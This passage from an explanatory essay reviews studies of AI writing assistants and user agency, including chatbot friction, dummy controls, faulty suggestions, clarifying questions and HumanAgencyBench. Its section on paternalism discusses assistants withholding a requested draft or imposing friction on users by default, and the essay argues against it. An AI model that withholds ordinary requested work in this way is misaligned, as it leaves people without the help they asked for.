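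At the end of the session, the researchers also tested how much people remembered of their own paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.88 for the paragraph written alone, 0.38 for the one written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.78 for the one written with only questions to help. Recall matters for messages because a sender may have to keep a promise or answer a question about what she wrote.

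Making people attempt an answer first didn't reliably improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest this is because the chatbot could still write the finished paragraph afterwards. But when they asked people which friction gave them the greatest sense of ownership, attempting an answer first came second. People valued stating their position before the AI elaborated on it, even though their ratings straight after the task had been fairly low.

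Some people got around the obstacles. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. Others found the effort misplaced. Questions can help a writer who is still undecided, but they got in the way of a participant who had already decided what to argue and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts." When the researchers asked people to design their own chatbot, many wanted to be able to turn the friction on and off.

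### Showing which words came from the AI

Another approach makes the AI's help easier to see without changing it. In the editor from *Who Owns the Text?*, suggestions appeared in grey and turned black when the writer accepted them. All the AI-assisted tasks used this colouring, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The colouring also left no lasting record, because accepted words looked the same as the writer's own. The researchers propose permanently marking AI text and showing a running percentage of the draft that came from AI.

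Some evidence suggests that a lasting record of where each part of a text came from helps. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) cites a tool by Hoque and colleagues that kept such a record. The tool increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by getting them to consider what the AI had contributed.

Marks on the AI's phrases take the writer little effort, like the labels that immigrants put on doubtful translations. Before sending her reply, the employee could check whether she agrees with the marked phrases. A running percentage of AI-written text would help her less, because a low figure might reassure her even if the AI had written the apology.

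### Controls that do nothing

Carrera and colleagues also tested how the look of a tool affects people's sense of control. They gave 18 writers, half of them professionals, one of three tools that all used GPT-3.5 to continue a text. One looked like a chat with a robot, and another had a single sparkling quill button. The third had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, none of which affected the text.

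Of the six people who used the third tool, five treated its menus and sliders as important ways to control it. One said that changing the settings gave them "more control over my work". Another turned down the verbosity and creativity settings and noticed that "it didn't really seem to do much of anything". These interviews show that useless controls can make a writer feel in charge, but they covered too few people to show how often this happens.

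All 18 people could actually steer the AI through their own text, because it continued whatever they had already written, but only five mentioned doing so. The visible controls may have distracted people from the one that worked.

The study's title comes from a participant's anecdote about a 1950s instant pancake batter. He said people felt that using it was cheating until the makers told them to add an egg, which the batter didn't need. A slider that a writer has to pump before she can send a prompt works in much the same way, except that she knows pumping it does nothing for her story.

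Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, set out four conditions that help distinguish real control from apparent control. A person must have relevant actions to take, those actions must affect the outcome, and she must be able to predict their effects and trace an outcome back to its cause. The dummy sliders met only the first condition.

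Adenuga and Dodge compare controls that have no effect to the close-door buttons in lifts, and accept them where little is at stake, as long as people also have real control. Such controls are poorly suited to an email admitting fault to a manager, because a writer who trusts a slider marked "formal" may not read the draft closely enough to notice that the slider did nothing.

### Why more controls can stop helping

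An interface can also have too many working controls. Adenuga and Dodge sketch a curve in which the first few controls add a good deal of agency, but adding more overwhelms the user, so the gain levels off or even reverses. The curve is a conjecture and isn't based on data.

Their four conditions suggest why it might be right. Suppose the employee's draft comes out too apologetic, and she has working settings for tone, style, creativity and length. She can't easily predict which setting will remove the apology, and if she changes two at once, she won't know which one worked. Deleting the apologetic sentence would take a few seconds and do exactly what she wants. Each new setting gives her another action to take but makes the effects of the others harder to predict.

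The phone study by Zindulka and colleagues is consistent with this, since the system with the most ways to steer a reply also produced the most replies missing a key point. But that system's users mostly seem to have ignored the controls, and nobody has shown that the controls overwhelmed them. Extra controls can fail for either reason. If people ignore them, removing some will do no harm, but it also won't get people to state their key points.

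### Whether people who feel in control check better

Feeling in control would be valuable in itself if it made people more careful. The closest test is *From Use to Oversight*, in which 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools had 20 minutes to write a cover letter. They could ask a version of GPT-3.5 for five suggestions at a time. The researchers made sure that two of every five contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

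Before the task, half the participants watched a video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked, for example how their own text and instructions shaped the suggestions. The researchers expected the second group to catch more mistakes. In a pilot with eight people, participants who learned how the tool worked had mistakes in 11 per cent of the suggestions they accepted, compared with 22 per cent for those who learned only how to use it.

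The main experiment found the opposite. People who had learned how the tool worked accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. They also tended to find the tool easier to use. The researchers suspect that understanding the tool made people trust it too much, although participants in both groups said in interviews that they had noticed mistakes in some suggestions.

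There are other possible explanations. The longer video lasted almost nine minutes and the other four, so the longer one may have left people more tired. Only 42 per cent of the people who watched it were native English speakers, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The researchers found no sign that this affected how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but they don't report the same check for errors in the finished letters.

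Both groups felt strongly in control, with no reliable difference between them, yet mistakes still got through. Similarly, people in Yan's simulation felt in control whether they blocked many unrequested actions or few. But the researchers varied what people understood about the tool, not how much control they felt, so the experiment can't show whether feeling in control makes people check more or less.

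Participants mostly said they felt in control because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted them, reject them and edit the text. These features let a writer correct a mistake but don't prompt her to look for one. Spelling mistakes are also easier to spot than a promise she didn't intend to make, so people might miss even more in a test that used errors of substance.

### When an assistant should ask first

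A writer's influence over a message depends largely on how the assistant responds to her request. Suppose the employee pastes in her colleague's email and types, "Write a polite reply saying he'll have the report by Thursday." The assistant could write the reply immediately, ask whether there was a reason for the delay, or offer questions to help her write it herself.

A question is worth her time if the answer is likely to change the message. Suppose she can answer in 15 seconds, and a draft written without her answer has a one-in-four chance of containing a wrong guess that takes two minutes to fix. Asking then saves her an average of 30 seconds of fixing for 15 seconds of answering. If she could fix the draft in half a minute, drafting first would be quicker. The assistant should still ask about the blame, because she might not notice a wrong guess in a fluent draft, and her manager would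 read it as an admission.

With multiple-choice questions like ResQ's, the software picks the points to answer, whereas an open question such as "What do you want him to know about the delay?" leaves that choice to the employee, even if the assistant then writes the sentences.

It makes most sense for an assistant to ask questions instead of writing a draft when a person hasn't decided what she thinks, or when she will have to remember and stand by what she says. It makes little sense when she is just confirming a meeting room.

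### What HumanAgencyBench measures

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how far AI assistants behave in ways that support people's agency. They used language models to write 3,000 requests from imaginary users, sent them to 25 models and had another model score the answers. Each answer starts with ten points and loses some for each fault on a list. The tests cover six kinds of behaviour:

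| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does |
|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money or other ordinary benefits |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph with one false statement, without asking for a correction |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on its answer |
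| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the solution |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to become, for example, a partner or financial adviser |

The first behaviour is the most relevant to messages. An assistant loses four of its ten points if it asks questions but misses the most important unknown, as the employee's assistant would if it asked whether she preferred "Hi" or "Dear" but never asked about the delay. The test of unusual values is also relevant, because a writer may want to be blunter or more formal than most people would advise.

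Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between companies and behaviours. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. Models that were more capable or had more training in following instructions didn't consistently do better. A single score would hide these differences, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a ranking or a score to maximise.

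The benchmark measures what assistants say to imaginary users, so it doesn't show how their replies affect real people's agency. A good clarifying question might annoy someone so much that she accepts the next draft unread. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials to find out how these behaviours affect people. Newer models may also score differently from the 25 they tested.

### The objection that this is paternalistic

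Someone who asks for a draft has already decided where to spend her effort. If the assistant replies with questions meant to make her think, it puts its developer's idea of her interests ahead of her own. That seems a poor way to support agency, which includes deciding what to delegate. A client who asks a lawyer for a letter would not want a writing lesson instead. Bandura counted directing a proxy, someone who acts on your behalf, as a form of agency.

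Sturgeon and colleagues concede part of this. An experienced user may know that her request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate best guess. An assistant that guessed would lose points on their benchmark. An assistant also loses points if it makes a major decision for a user who has explained why they want it to, or if it agrees to be a companion, although they acknowledge that some people would find companionship appropriate. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with their view of what is good for people.

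The usual reply is that people don't always want later what they ask for now. Users tended to approve of Claude's replies when these made decisions for them, but not when they had acted on the replies and regretted it. This shows that approval in the moment is a poor guide to people's interests, but not that an assistant can tell which requests a person will regret. Most people who ask for an email probably only need the email written.

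The objection applies much more strongly to withholding a draft to make someone think than to asking for a fact the assistant needs. A human secretary would be paternalistic if she refused to type a letter until the employee had reflected on it. She wouldn't be if she asked, "Do you want to mention that his figures were late?", because only the employee can answer that.

People can also choose friction for themselves. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025 and which guides users through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer. Someone who turns it on is using software to stick to a goal, as people do when they block distracting websites. Imposing friction on everyone by default is harder to justify, especially since it would demand the most effort from people who find typing hardest. At 1.7 words a minute, a ten-word answer to a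 clarifying question takes about six minutes to type.

An assistant could often avoid the conflict by writing the draft but leaving the important decision to the writer. The employee's reply might promise the report by Thursday, then leave a marked gap that she can delete or fill with an explanation for the delay. She would get the draft she asked for without the AI's guess about who was to blame. Unlike a slider that does nothing, the gap would direct her effort to the part of the message she most needs to decide. None of these experiments tested such gaps, however, and some people would no doubt delete them without thinking.
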